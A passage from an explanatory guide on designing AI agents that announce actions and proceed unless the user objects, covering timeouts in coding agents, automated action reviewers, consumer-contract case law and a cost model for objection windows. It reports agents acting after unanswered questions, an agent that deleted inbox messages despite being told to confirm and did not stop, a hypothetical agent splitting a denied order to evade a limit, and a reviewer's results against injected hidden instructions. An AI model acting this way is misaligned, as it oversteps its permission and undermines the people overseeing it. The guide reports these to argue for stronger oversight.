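Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* does not give the length of the Jules timer. It presents automatic approval as a convenience that spares users having to "babysit" the agent.

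The rule for Devin, Cognition's coding agent, is less certain. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback before it proceeds, though users can change this in the settings or click "Wait for my approval". In May 2025, Cognition's *Devin 2.1* announced that Devin would wait only when it was unsure about its plan, and that the company would phase out the setting for proceeding automatically. But the documentation still described the setting and the thirty-second wait in July 2026. Devin therefore probably still waits thirty seconds by default, but anyone who relies on the pause should test it first.

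Waiting only when the agent is unsure reduces interruptions, and the agent's confidence can be informative. Cognition reports that tasks Devin rated green, its highest confidence level, were twice as likely as those it rated red to produce code that developers merged into their projects. But an agent can be sure that a plan will work without knowing whether the user wants it, as when the purchasing agent is quite certain that it can buy the toner but doesn't know whether it should.

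OpenAI's coding agent Codex has separate rules for questions and permissions. Mercer (*Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, 2026) explains that a question may include a time limit, after which the program displaying it can settle it without the user. "Mercer" is a pen name at Aident, a company that sells tools for agents, so this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own documentation. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a request to run a command or change a file needs an explicit answer, such as accept, decline or cancel. For connected apps, tools labeled as destructive always require approval.

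It also matters who sets the time limit. In Codex, the model can add a time limit to its own question, and Mercer notes that telling it not to does not always work. OpenClaw, another AI agent, has a ten-minute approval window for certain delegated calls, which its model can't change. OpenClaw's approach is better here because an agent should not decide how long its user has to stop it.

Cursor's timeout, described earlier, can leave users with a feature built without a plan. According to a reply in *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, they can avoid this by selecting planning mode before they send a request or by having Cursor approve mode changes automatically. Notifications can alert users when Cursor asks to change modes, but do not give them more time to answer.

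The consequences of proceeding depend on what the agent was waiting for.

When a question times out, an agent that proceeds has to guess the answer. The guess hardly matters if the question was which of two files to read first, but it matters a great deal if the question was which client should get a refund. Mercer suggests letting the agent choose the narrowest option for read-only research, but making it wait before it writes or deletes anything, sends messages or buys things.

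If the user doesn't respond to a plan in time, the agent starts on a series of steps that the user may not have read. This can still be reasonable if the results are easy to discard. Jules copies the user's code onto a virtual machine, a simulated computer, before it makes a plan. A wrong plan should therefore mainly waste time, at least until someone adopts the new code.

An agent that proceeds when a permission request times out is acting without the permission it was supposed to need, and there may be no later check. It should therefore normally treat a timeout as a refusal.

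An agent that asks first may still act without an answer. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a Cursor user reports that after some questions timed out, the agent built the plan while still in planning mode and tried to push changes to a database. Jeremy_Taylor, in *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode*, describes skipped questions as a constant problem. Designers can limit the damage by requiring separate approval for database changes, so that an unanswered question about the plan can't lead to one.

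### Having a second model review the action

Some makers have a second AI model check the work when the user is away. Google added one to its coding agent, Jules, in January 2026. According to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), the Planning Critic reviews and improves every plan that goes ahead without a human's approval, before Jules writes any code. Google says that this reduced task failure rates by 9.5%, but doesn't give the original rate or say whether the figure is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If 20 tasks in 100 had failed before, about 18 would fail after a relative reduction of 9.5%, but only 10 or 11 after a drop of 9.5 percentage points.

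OpenAI has published more about its equivalent for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that still lets Codex act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Before Codex can act outside the sandbox, a separate agent assesses the action based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or denies it.

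The researchers illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

The researchers measured safety separately, using test cases they had partly generated themselves. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped by, for example, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It blocked 99.3% of attacks in which hidden instructions tried to make Codex run hostile code or leak data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included attacks that deleted or altered data, although they considered many of the missed cases too minor to block.

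A reviewer that catches 90.3% of dangerous actions misses about one for every nine it stops. If that rate held in OpenAI's example and all seven denials were right, the 713 approvals would probably include one that the reviewer should have stopped. That may still be better than a tired person approving 720 requests, but the researchers did not publish a comparison with people's mistakes. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer and that it does not guarantee security.

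In this design, the reviewer makes the decision, so the user's silence does not count as evidence of consent. She needs to have agreed to the reviewer and to the kinds of action it can approve.

A reviewer can check whether the toner order is safe and fits the manager's instructions. It can detect that the agent is about to buy 50 boxes instead of five, or pay an unfamiliar supplier. But it has no information about the three boxes she found in the cupboard this morning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that someone should have measured how well a check works, and that the check should be independent of the agent. Two copies of the same model may misread an instruction in the same way.

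Designers should also decide what a denial covers. Suppose the reviewer rejects an $800 order for exceeding the limit, and the agent submits two $400 orders instead. The manager would not welcome this workaround. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach, and an automated reviewer should make the same distinction. OpenAI stops Codex after repeated denials, which at least limits how long it can keep trying.

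### Working out which design fits

An approval gate and notify-then-act produce the same result whenever the manager answers in time. If she doesn't, the agent acts only under notify-then-act. Notify-then-act is therefore better than a gate only if the unwanted actions it lets through do less harm than holding up the wanted ones would.

Notify-then-act differs from reporting afterwards only if she sees the notice in time and objects.

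The harm from an unwanted action depends first on whether anyone can undo it. Calling an action "reversible" is too vague without saying who can undo it, until when and at what cost. For example, a supplier may cancel an order for free until it ships, then charge $40 to take it back, and refuse all returns after 30 days. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) describes an intermediate design in which a system records medication automatically and the user can undo the entry, which lets the user object after the act instead of before it. Undoing the entry corrects the log, but it can't undo a dose that someone has already taken because the log was wrong.

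The designer should also consider how bad a mistake would be, since many irreversible acts are harmless. Printing a page can't be undone, but an office doesn't need to approve every print job. The worst likely mistake matters more than the average one. If an agent pays 200 invoices correctly and then sends $30,000 to a fraudster, the correct payments don't make up for the loss.

Asking first is more attractive when an action affects other people. By staying silent, the manager can accept a risk to her own budget, but she can't accept one on behalf of a client whose details the agent is about to publish. Third parties also act on what the agent sends them. A supplier may turn away another customer to fill the order, and canceling it won't bring that customer back.

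The designer has to weigh all this against the harm from delay. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues for more autonomy when an action is reversible, when there is too little time for competent review, or when waiting helps an attacker. Isolating a hacked computer is a good example. But a two-minute objection window would be a poor solution if a person needs twenty minutes to understand the problem. The organization should instead authorize such actions in advance and have the agent report them at once.

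Both comparisons depend partly on whether the user is likely to be available. An approval gate is a small burden if she is at her desk and answers quickly, but an objection window gives her no protection if she is on a flight and can't see the notice. Notify-then-act is most useful for someone who usually sees her messages but would rather not answer each one.

This suggests the following order of decisions for an action that is within the agent's general role.

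1. If a mistake could do serious harm that nobody can fully undo, or could seriously affect someone outside the arrangement, ask first.
2. If a mistake would be trivial or easy to undo, and the user has already permitted this kind of action, act and report it.
3. If the action falls between these, announce it and allow time for an objection, provided that the user has agreed to this and will probably see the notice.
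4. If she has not agreed, or probably won't see it, ask.

An agent needs separate authority, granted in advance, to act in an emergency, as with the hacked computer. When two rules apply to the same action, the designer should use the stricter one. Yan built this into software that sits between an agent and its tools. The software applies the most restrictive matching rule and refers any action that no rule covers to the user.

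### The toner, the files and the client

The agent should announce the toner order in the office chat and place it if the manager does not object. She has agreed to this arrangement for toner, and she normally reads the chat. A mistake would cost at most $500, and probably much less because the usual supplier takes back unopened boxes. Waiting for her approval would also be safe, but the printers may run out if she is too busy to answer for two days.

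Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the agent finds a cheaper supplier that does not accept returns, it should ask first, and the agreement does not cover a new supplier anyway. If her calendar shows that she is away until Thursday and the office has two weeks' supply of toner, the agent should wait, since waiting would do no harm. It may still have authority to buy the toner, but the objection window would be useless while she is away. If she is tired of hearing about $12 boxes of envelopes, she could let the agent buy them and send her a list every Friday.

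**The file deletion.** Suppose the shared drive is nearly full, and the agent finds 2,000 scanned invoices that look like duplicates. Deleting them can't be undone if the deletion is permanent, and one of them may be the only legible copy of an invoice that the tax authorities will want to see. The agent should ask first, and tell her how many files it would delete, how it identified them and whether a backup exists.

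The designer can make this decision much easier by changing the action. If the agent moves the files to a folder from which anyone can restore them, a mistake takes a few minutes to fix, and notify-then-act is reasonable if the user has agreed to it. But if that folder empties itself after 30 days, the files will be permanently deleted because nobody objected. Deletion is a separate action, and moving the files does not establish that the user wants them deleted. The folder should keep them until she agrees to delete them. If the drive runs short of space before then, the agent has a good reason to remind her.

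Requiring approval is also useless if the agent can act without it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Because the model may not follow instructions, the software that carries out the deletion has to block it until she approves, and a stop command has to work regardless of what the model does.

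Suppose a client asks whether the office can finish a job by the end of the month, and the agent writes a reply that says yes. The agent should show the manager the exact text and wait for her approval before sending it. The students who disliked having an agent send an email unseen had a good point, because nobody can take the reply back once the client has read it. The client may turn down another firm because of it, and the office may have made a promise it has to keep.

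Here too the designer can separate the harmless part from the risky one. The agent can look up the schedule and write the draft without asking, so the manager only has to read a few lines and press "send". She could give the agent standing permission to send a fixed acknowledgment, such as "We have received your message and will reply within two working days", and look at the log later. That permission should not extend to replies that include a date, a price or an apology.

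If she is away and the client needs an answer by five o'clock, the agent should ask a colleague who has authority to give one. The deadline makes the delay more harmful, but it gives the agent no information about whether the office can finish the job.

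## Writing the notice and making sure it arrives

The manager has agreed that the office agent can announce its toner order in the chat and place it if she does not object. If the chat service is down that morning, or she mistakes the message for a receipt, she won't know there is anything to object to, so her silence isn't evidence that she wants the toner.

Courts mostly face this problem when a company argues that a customer or worker accepted its standard terms by carrying on as before.

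### A warranty brochure and a missing email

Norcia bought a Galaxy S4 phone and later brought a class action against Samsung, alleging that it had misrepresented the phone's performance. Samsung wanted the dispute to go to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial, because a warranty brochure in the phone's box contained an arbitration clause. In *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California, refused to require arbitration. It held that Norcia had not signed the brochure or otherwise shown that he accepted the clause, and that Samsung had not proved any exception to California's general rule that silence is not consent.

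Samsung put its terms in the box, but few people would expect to find in a warranty brochure that they had given up their right to a trial. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Questions Validity Under California Law Of Contract Terms*, the problem was that Samsung had not adequately disclosed that the box contained contract terms. Most American courts that have considered the question hold that customers accept enclosed terms by keeping the product. The Ninth Circuit doubted that California follows this rule but left the question open, so a clearly marked contract might have been binding.

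If the manager mistakes the agent's announcement for a receipt, she is in much the same position as Norcia. She received the message, but nothing about it suggested that she had a decision to make.

In *Jackson v. Amazon*, the company could not show that its message had arrived. Drickey Jackson delivered parcels for Amazon's Flex program. The terms he accepted when he signed up in December 2016 let Amazon change them by giving notice, and treated drivers who kept working afterwards as having agreed. Amazon claimed that in October 2019 it had emailed drivers new terms with a broader arbitration clause. In 2021 Jackson sued Amazon, alleging that it had monitored drivers' private Facebook groups, and Amazon argued that he had accepted the 2019 terms by continuing to make deliveries.

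The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Jackson v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2023). Judge Schroeder wrote that drivers could not agree to new terms without notice of them, and that Amazon had to prove it gave notice. Amazon produced only a written statement that it had sent an email, with no copy or description of the email and no evidence that Jackson received it. The 2016 terms therefore still applied, and the court let Jackson continue his lawsuit because the arbitration clause in those terms did not cover it. Judge Graber disagreed about the scope of that clause but agreed that the 2016 terms governed.

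Judge Schroeder contrasted this with two earlier cases in which companies did have evidence. Uber had emailed users to say that its terms had changed, set out the new terms and warned that anyone who kept using the service would be agreeing to them. Facebook had announced its update in the subject line of an email, linked to the new terms and posted a second notification in each user's News Feed. In both cases, the trial courts held that people who kept using the service had agreed to the new terms.

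Amazon's fallback argument was that drivers should have checked for changes themselves, because the 2016 terms made them "responsible for reviewing this Agreement regularly" and the new version was available in the app. Judge Schroeder replied that this "stands the law's notice requirement on its head", because it is unreasonable to expect workers to monitor their contracts constantly. She also cited a draft *Restatement* on consumer contracts. Under that draft, a business that wants to change a term must give the customer reasonable notice of the new term and a reasonable opportunity to reject it, so a general warning that terms may change is not enough.

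Many agents list upcoming actions on a dashboard, but a manager who has to keep opening it to check for new ones is in the same position as the drivers. A designer who treats that list as notice is relying on Amazon's fallback argument.

These cases do not establish that a good notice is always enough. Goldman (2023), in *Amazon Screws Up Its TOS Amendments (Again)*, notes that the Ninth Circuit again avoided deciding whether users must actively agree to each change. He expects lower courts to become stricter in the meantime. A designer should therefore treat both the notice and the manager's earlier agreement as necessary.

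### How a book club must announce its next book

American consumer law has detailed rules for announcing an action and then going ahead with it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, wrote them in 1973 for "prenotification negative option plans." A negative option is a sales term that lets the seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance. In a prenotification plan, such as a book club, the seller announces each selection, then ships it and charges for it unless the member declines.

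The rule protects people who have already joined. It defines a subscriber as someone who has agreed to the benefits and obligations of membership, so a club cannot recruit people by sending them announcements and treating their silence as agreement.

The full text appears in the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). The club's promotional material must clearly disclose seven things:

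1. The member has to notify the club if she doesn't want a selection, in the way the club specifies.
2. She may have to buy a minimum number of books.
3. Once she has bought that minimum, she can cancel at any time.
4. Her bills may or may not include postage and handling.
5. She will have at least ten days to mail back a refusal.
6. If an announcement reaches her too late for that, the club will credit her for a returned book and cover the return postage.
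7. The club will send announcements at a stated frequency, up to a stated maximum per year.

Before it ships each book, the club must mail the member an announcement that identifies the book and a form for refusing it. The form must make clear that she will receive the book unless she refuses it, explain how to use the form, and give a deadline either for her to mail it or for the club to receive it.

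The club has to allow for slow mail. If its deadline is the date by which it must receive the member's form, it has to mail the announcement at least 20 days earlier. Suppose it mails an announcement on March 1 with a deadline of March 21, and the announcement arrives on March 6. If the member's refusal is postmarked by March 18, the club must credit her for the returned book even if the form arrives after the deadline, so she has 12 days to decide.

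If the announcement instead takes two weeks to arrive, she has only three days before March 18. The ten days run from when she receives it, even though the club mailed it on time. She can return the book for full credit, and the club guarantees the return postage. If the club knows she had less than ten days, it must tell her about this right.

The club cannot send a member a different book from the one she ordered without her express consent. After a member who has met her minimum cancels in writing, one more book may arrive, and she can return it for credit. Any later shipment counts as unordered merchandise, which the law discussed earlier lets her keep for free.

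The rule puts the risk of late mail on the club, which seems right because the club chooses when to send the announcement and profits if nobody refuses. But the remedy works only if the member can return the book. An agent that emails a client before the manager has seen the notice cannot offer her a comparable remedy, so it has to make sure the notice arrives before it acts.

### The rule's standing in 2026

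This rule is still in force, although the FTC tried to replace it in 2024 with a version that covered negative options much more widely. The new version required sellers to get unambiguous consent to the negative option before charging anyone, and to provide a simple way to cancel. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the amendments on July 8, 2025, because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis that the law required. That failure was procedural, so the decision isn't evidence that the amended rule was a bad idea.

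On February 12, 2026, the FTC restored the old text. A month later, in *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), it asked for public comments on whether to modernize the rule. The FTC included no draft text and asked whether a new rule was necessary at all, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). Comments closed on April 13, and the FTC does not appear to have proposed a rule since.

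The restored rule is very narrow. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to only 25 sellers. It does not cover automatic renewals, free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, or plans in which customers agree once to regular deliveries. The FTC mainly deals with those through individual lawsuits. In May 2026 Shutterstock agreed to pay $35 million to settle claims about its subscriptions, without admitting or denying most of the allegations, according to the National Law Review's *FTC’s Shutterstock Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of Auto-Renewal Practices*. The FTC based that case partly on a 2010 statute that requires online sellers to get express informed consent before charging customers through a negative option. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) reports that the FTC was still suing companies over subscription practices in the fall.

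The office's own purchasing agent is not a seller, so the book-club rule does not apply to it. A toner supplier that signed up offices for announced shipments might well have to follow the rule. The rule is a useful model for everyone else because it covers both what the notice must contain and what happens when the notice comes late.

### What the toner notice should contain

Here is a notice of the kind an AI model might easily write if nobody gave it a format:

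> Hi! We're getting a bit low on supplies, so I'm planning to take care of a restock this afternoon. Let me know if you have any thoughts!

The manager can't tell from this short, friendly notice what the agent will buy, how much it will cost or when it will be too late to stop it. "Planning to" suggests that the agent has not decided yet. "Let me know if you have any thoughts" sounds like an invitation to chat, but this is her only chance to refuse. If she reads the notice between meetings, she will probably move on without replying.

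A better version takes only a little longer to read:

> **I will order toner at 3:00 p.m. New York time today, Tuesday, October 13, unless you object.** I will buy five black cartridges for the second-floor printer from Harlow Office Supply, our usual supplier. The total is $492, including tax and delivery, on the office card. You can stop the order by replying "skip" here before 3:00 p.m. If you don't reply, I will place it. After I order, Harlow will cancel for free until the cartridges ship, usually the next morning. Once they ship, it charges $15 to take back unopened boxes.

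The agent posts this at 11 a.m., which gives her the four working hours she agreed to.

The first line has to state the act, the deadline and the consequence of silence, because a phone may show nothing else. Facebook's subject line for its new terms did something similar. If the first line had been "Weekly supplies update", the user might not have read the rest of the notice, however well it was written.

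The notice should describe the act specifically enough for the user to spot a mistake. "Five black cartridges for the second-floor printer" lets the user object that the printer broke last week, which "supplies" would not. The agent must do exactly what it announced. If the cartridges are out of stock, it must send a new notice with a new deadline before buying a different brand, for the same reason that a book club cannot substitute one book for another.

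**The cost** should be the total she will pay, including tax, delivery and any later payments. A notice that gives a price of $492 but leaves out a monthly subscription would mislead her. If the price rises before three o'clock, the agent should start again with a new notice, even if the new price is within her $500 limit, because the limit only determines what the agent may announce, and the price she decided not to object to was $492.

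**The recipient** of a purchase is whoever gets the money, and the recipients of an email are everyone it is addressed or copied to. The manager might be happy for a draft contract to go to a client but object if it is also going to the client's competitor. She may also recognize a fake supplier when the agent does not.

The deadline needs a date and a time zone. Many servers keep time in UTC, the international reference clock, and 15:00 UTC is 11 a.m. in New York in October. If the agent copied "15:00" from its server into the chat, the deadline would pass as the notice went out, but the manager would think she had until 3 p.m. If she is traveling, the notice should also give the deadline in her local time.

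The sentence about what happens if the manager does not reply is useful even in an office that has used the agent for months, because a colleague covering for her may not know that the agent acts unless someone objects. A book club that treats silence as acceptance has to repeat such a sentence on each form, and section 308 no. 5 of the German Civil Code would require much the same of a bank.

The agent should accept "no", "don't", "not yet" and "wait, we have three boxes" as well as "skip", because people in a hurry may forget the official word. If it can't tell whether a reply is an objection, it should hold the order and ask her. A question such as "Is this the cheap brand?" shows that she is still deciding, even though it isn't a refusal.

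Finally, she needs to know whether she can undo the act, until when and at what cost. This helps her decide how carefully to read the rest. If she can cancel the order for free until the next morning, she can reasonably spend ten seconds on the notice.

A notice with all this still won't help someone who gets 40 a day. The book-club rule requires the seller to disclose the maximum number of announcements in advance, and a designer could disclose a maximum number of notices when the manager makes her agreement. If the agent expects to send three notices a week but starts sending three an hour, it should stop and ask whether she still wants the arrangement.

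### Answers that arrive while time is running out

In 2026, users of the coding tool Cursor described on its forum several ways a timer had gone wrong. Their reports concern questions that a coding agent asked and the user was supposed to answer, but an objection can fail in the same ways. The reports don't show how often these failures happen.

In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user reports that he was typing his own answer to the agent's question when the time ran out. The panel cleared without warning, and he lost everything he had written. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, another user describes the agent asking up to ten questions at once, some of which took thought and investigation to answer. The model continued before the user could finish, and the answers already written were lost.

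In the office, this failure would mean that the order goes through before the manager finishes objecting. At 2:58 she types "No, there are three boxes in the", but somebody comes to her desk before she sends it. At 3:00 the agent finds no message from her and buys the toner.

The remedy is to pause the countdown when she starts to reply and hold the order until she sends her reply or tells the agent to proceed. The Cursor user asked for any selection or typing to cancel the timeout automatically. Opening the notice should not pause the countdown, or the agent would wait forever whenever she read a notice and had no objection. If she leaves a reply unfinished, the agent can ask a few minutes later whether she wanted to stop the order. Some chat programs do not let an agent see that a person is typing, so notices sent through them should have a "Wait" button that she can press before she starts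 to write.

A Cursor employee replied that the company had removed this timer, but the user tested the build that should have included the change. He left one question untouched, typed part of an answer to another, and selected an option in a third without pressing "Continue". All three timed out, though the one with the partly typed answer took longer. The employee passed the results to Cursor's engineers but could not say when they would fix the problem. A designer who decides to remove or pause a timer should therefore run the same three tests on the version people use.

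An objection can also be in transit when the deadline passes. The manager may press "send" at 2:59 on a train and reconnect at 3:01. The book club has to honor a refusal mailed at least three days before the return date, even if it arrives late. An agent should likewise judge an objection by when the manager sent it. It can wait a minute or two after the deadline for delayed messages, and it should check for objections just before placing the order. If an objection arrives after that, the agent should tell her at once that the order has gone through and whether she can still cancel it.

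### A panel that no longer works

The same Cursor user found that the question panel stayed open after the timeout, as if he could still answer. Submitting an answer had no effect, but the model appeared to be processing it, so any new message he typed went into a queue. He had to press "Stop" before he could use the chat again.

This is worse than a panel that disappears, because the user could believe he had answered instead of knowing that something had gone wrong. In the office example, the manager would click "Skip" and see nothing unusual, but the toner would still arrive on Thursday. The designer might not learn of the problem either, because a log of received objections would not include the manager's.

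When the time runs out, the software should close the panel or clearly mark it as expired, and replace the button with the current status, such as "Ordered at 3:00 p.m. Cancel with Harlow?" If the panel stays open, the software should pass on late answers or tell the user that it did not send them. It should also confirm an objection that arrives in time with a short message, such as "Skipped. I won't order the toner," so that a user who doesn't see one knows to try again.

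The designer also has to keep testing, while the agent is running, that objections reach it. If the chat service stops passing replies to the agent at noon, the user will seem to have ignored every later notice, even if they objected. The agent then has no reason to treat the lack of an objection as permission.

### Recording "no answer" as no answer

In all three tests, Cursor sent the model the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", although the user had not skipped anything. A Cursor employee confirmed in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions* that the model could not distinguish a user who had opted out from one who had run out of time. One commenter reported that the model received identical text in both cases, so it treated users who had run out of time as if they had accepted the defaults. He called this a safety problem for questions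 with serious consequences.

Cursor's planning-mode prompt, described earlier, had a different version of the fault: it recorded a missing answer as a refusal. The user who reported this in *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough* received no notification and found out only after returning from another task.

"No answer" should be a separate result. The commenter suggested telling the model something like "prompt timed out; user did not respond", which would let it stop and wait. This change is easy and clearly an improvement, but it still relies on the model to respond sensibly. For a purchase, the ordering software should apply the timeout rule itself, so that the model cannot treat a missing answer as approval.

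Accurate records also prevent anyone from later mistaking ten timeouts for ten approvals when deciding how much freedom to give the agent.

### Checking that the notice arrived

Amazon lost partly because it could not show what its email had contained. An agent's log should keep an exact copy of each notice as the manager saw it, with the time it was sent, the channel and the account it went to. The log should separately record whether the chat service delivered the notice and whether her screen displayed it, because "sent" only means that the agent tried to deliver it.

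Even a record that the user's screen displayed the notice does not prove that she read it, since she may have scrolled past it or left the chat open while she was at lunch.

With these records, the office agent can respond to each situation differently:

| What happened by the deadline | What to record | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| She replied "skip" | Objected | Cancel the order and confirm |
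| She replied "yes" | Approved | Place the order |
| Her screen displayed the notice, and she did not reply | No answer, displayed | Place the order, as she agreed |
| The chat delivered the notice, but her screen never displayed it | No answer, not displayed | Remind her and wait if the delay would do little harm |
| She started a reply but did not send it | Reply unfinished | Hold the order and ask |
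| The chat service failed to deliver the notice | Not delivered | Hold the order and send the notice again |

The fourth row is the most debatable. She agreed to watch the chat, so the agent may well have permission to go ahead even if she neglected to look. But the earlier example of 100 notices shows how much a reminder could help. The manager stopped seven unwanted orders, but three more went through among the 30 whose notices she had not seen in time. If the agent had held those 30 until she replied, it would have placed 63 orders, all of them wanted, without contacting her again. It would also have delayed 27 orders she wanted. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay would do. An office with two weeks' supply of toner loses almost nothing by waiting, while a print shop with one cartridge left may lose a day's work.

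The last row should not depend on the circumstances in this way. If the chat service reports an error, the manager has had no notice, so her silence is not a failure to object. The same applies if the agent posted the notice in the wrong channel or sent it to an account she no longer uses. If the service returns neither a confirmation nor an error, the agent should treat the notice as undelivered.

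The agent could email her to alert her to the problem and ask for a yes. But her promise to speak up covered only the office chat, so her four working hours to object don't run from an email unless she has agreed to that too. Once the chat works again, the agent should post a fresh notice and count the four hours from its delivery. If the first attempt failed at 11 a.m. and the second gets through at 2 p.m., an order at 3 p.m. would leave her only one hour to object. With a working day that ends at 5 p.m., her new deadline is 10 a.m. on Wednesday.

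## Setting the length of the objection window

The manager agreed to a window of four working hours, but it could have been one hour or twenty. A longer window gives her a better chance of seeing the notice and objecting, but it also delays every order she wants, which in the earlier example was 90 out of 100. To choose a length, a designer has to work out how strongly her silence indicates approval and how much harm each hour of waiting does.

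### How much silence shows

Three numbers matter here.

- *p* is the chance that she wants the order, judged before the agent sends the notice.
- *s* is the chance that she sees the notice in time.
- *d* is the chance that she objects when she sees a notice of an order she doesn't want.

Assume for now that she never replies about an order she wants. An unwanted order also produces silence, unless she both sees the notice and objects, which has a chance of *s* × *d*. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that she wants an order after staying silent is:

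*P*(wants it, given silence) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *sd*)]

If she never looks at her messages, *s* is zero and the formula gives *p*, so her silence is no evidence that she wanted the order. In the earlier example, she saw 70 of the 100 notices and objected to every unwanted order she saw. With *p* = 0.9 and *sd* = 0.7, the formula gives 97%. This matches the example, where 90 of the 93 orders that went ahead were wanted.

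That 97% is an average. The chance is still 90% for the 30 orders whose notices she never saw, so a record of which notices her screen displayed is more useful than a slightly longer window.

### Three hours for the toner

Waiting longer raises *s*. Suppose that in any given minute she is equally likely to notice the message if she hasn't already, and that she takes an average time *τ* to do so. Then the chance that she has seen it after a time *T* is:

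*s*(*T*) = 1 − exp(−*T*/*τ*)

Let *L* be the loss from an unwanted order and *c* the hourly cost of delay. The expected cost of a window of length *T* is the chance that an unwanted order gets through, multiplied by the loss, plus the cost of waiting:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d* × *s*(*T*))*L* + *cT*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user wants 90% of orders, objects to 90% of the unwanted ones she sees, and takes two hours on average to notice a message. An unwanted order wastes $500, and each hour of delay costs $5.

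| Window | Chance she wants it, if silent | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $50 |
| 30 seconds | 90% | $50 |
| 1 hour | 93% | $37 |
| 2 hours | 95% | $32 |
| 3 hours | 97% | $30 |
| 4 hours | 98% | $31 |
| 8 hours | 99% | $46 |

At first, waiting prevents losses at a rate of $22.50 an hour and costs only $5 an hour. As time passes, she is more likely to have seen the notice already, so further waiting achieves less. After about three hours it prevents only $5 an hour, and the agent should stop waiting. In general, the best window is:

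*T*\* = *τ* ln[(1 − *p*)*dL* / (*cτ*)]

"ln" is the natural logarithm. The bracket equals 45/10, or 4.5, which gives a window of 3.0 hours. If the bracket is 1 or less, the best window is zero, because even the first minute of waiting loses more than it saves.

The four-hour window in her agreement costs only about $1 more than the best possible window, so the length doesn't need to be exact. But the 30-second window saves only about 15 cents compared with giving no notice, because she has less than a half-percent chance of seeing the message in that time.

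An approval gate does better than any window in the table. If she answers as soon as she notices the request, the average delay is two hours, which costs $10. If she also mistakenly approves one in ten of the unwanted orders, that adds $5, for a total of $15 plus the cost of answering.

This weakens the case for notify-then-act, because an objection window runs for its full length even if she reads the notice in the first minute and likes it, whereas an approval gate lets the agent act as soon as she answers. With the best window, the two designs differ in cost by exactly *cT*\*, or about $15 here. Notify-then-act is therefore cheaper only if answering costs her more than about $15, and typing "yes" costs less than that.

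The window can still be worth using in two cases. If she reads requests but forgets to answer them, and her average time to answer exceeds about five hours, the gate costs more than the window. If delay costs 5 cents an hour instead of $5, the best window grows to about 12 hours, but the extra waiting costs only 61 cents, and sparing her a reply could well be worth that. Katz's analysis of replies also supports the window, since a gate requires a reply to every order and a window only to the unwanted ones. Notify-then-act suits frequent, routine orders that aren't urgent.

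### When the user is already at the screen

Now suppose she is working in the chat window and notices messages after 20 seconds on average. With everything else the same, the best window is about two and a half minutes, at an expected cost of $5.23. A gate costs $5.03 plus the cost of her answering, so the window and the gate cost nearly the same.

For this user, 30 seconds of silence raises the chance that she wants the order from 90% to 97%. The manager who was away from her screen had to stay silent for three hours to provide the same evidence. A 30-second timer like Devin's may therefore be fairly informative when the user is watching, but almost worthless when she has gone to lunch. The legal periods of ten days or two months suit people who deal with their mail even less often.

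A designer who guesses wrong about whether the user is at her desk will choose a window that costs more than it needs to. If the user is away, the two-and-a-half-minute window costs $49, almost as much as giving no notice. If she is at her desk, the three-hour window costs $20 instead of about $5.

Suppose she is at her desk for half the notices and the agent can't tell which half. The best single window is then a little over an hour and a half, at an average cost of $23. If the agent can tell, and uses the right window each time, the average cost falls below $18. The agent could reasonably use the chat program's "active" indicator for this, provided it treats an unclear status as "away".

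### Changing the assumptions

The invented numbers matter more than the formula. This table changes one at a time.

| Change to the toner example | Best window | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 hours | $30 |
| She wants 80% of orders | 4.4 hours | $42 |
| She wants 98% of orders | None | $10 |
| She objects to half the unwanted orders she sees | 1.8 hours | $44 |
| She objects to a fifth of them | None | $50 |
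| She never sees 30% of notices, however long the wait | 2.3 hours | $40 |
| An unwanted order costs $100 | None | $10 |
| Delay costs 50 cents an hour | 7.6 hours | $10 |

"None" in this table can mean that the window is either unnecessary or useless. It is unnecessary if she wants 98% of orders or if mistakes cost little. The agent can then order first and report afterwards, as long as she has permitted that. The window is useless if she objects to only a fifth of the unwanted orders she sees. The expected cost is then still $50, and the agent should ask her instead.

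The same caution applies when she never sees 30% of the notices. The formula gives a shorter window because waiting achieves less, but a designer should first find out why she doesn't see those notices.

The $500 loss is also too high a figure for orders from the office's usual supplier, which charges $15 to take back unopened boxes. With the other numbers unchanged, a window is worth having only if an unwanted order costs more than about $111. On cost alone, the agent should buy the toner at once and tell her. But it must wait, because she agreed to four hours' notice. The formula can help her decide what to agree to, but the agent can't use it to release itself from that agreement. A 97% chance that she wants the toner is not permission either, for the same reason that Vogt's good guess about Madden did not give him a lease.

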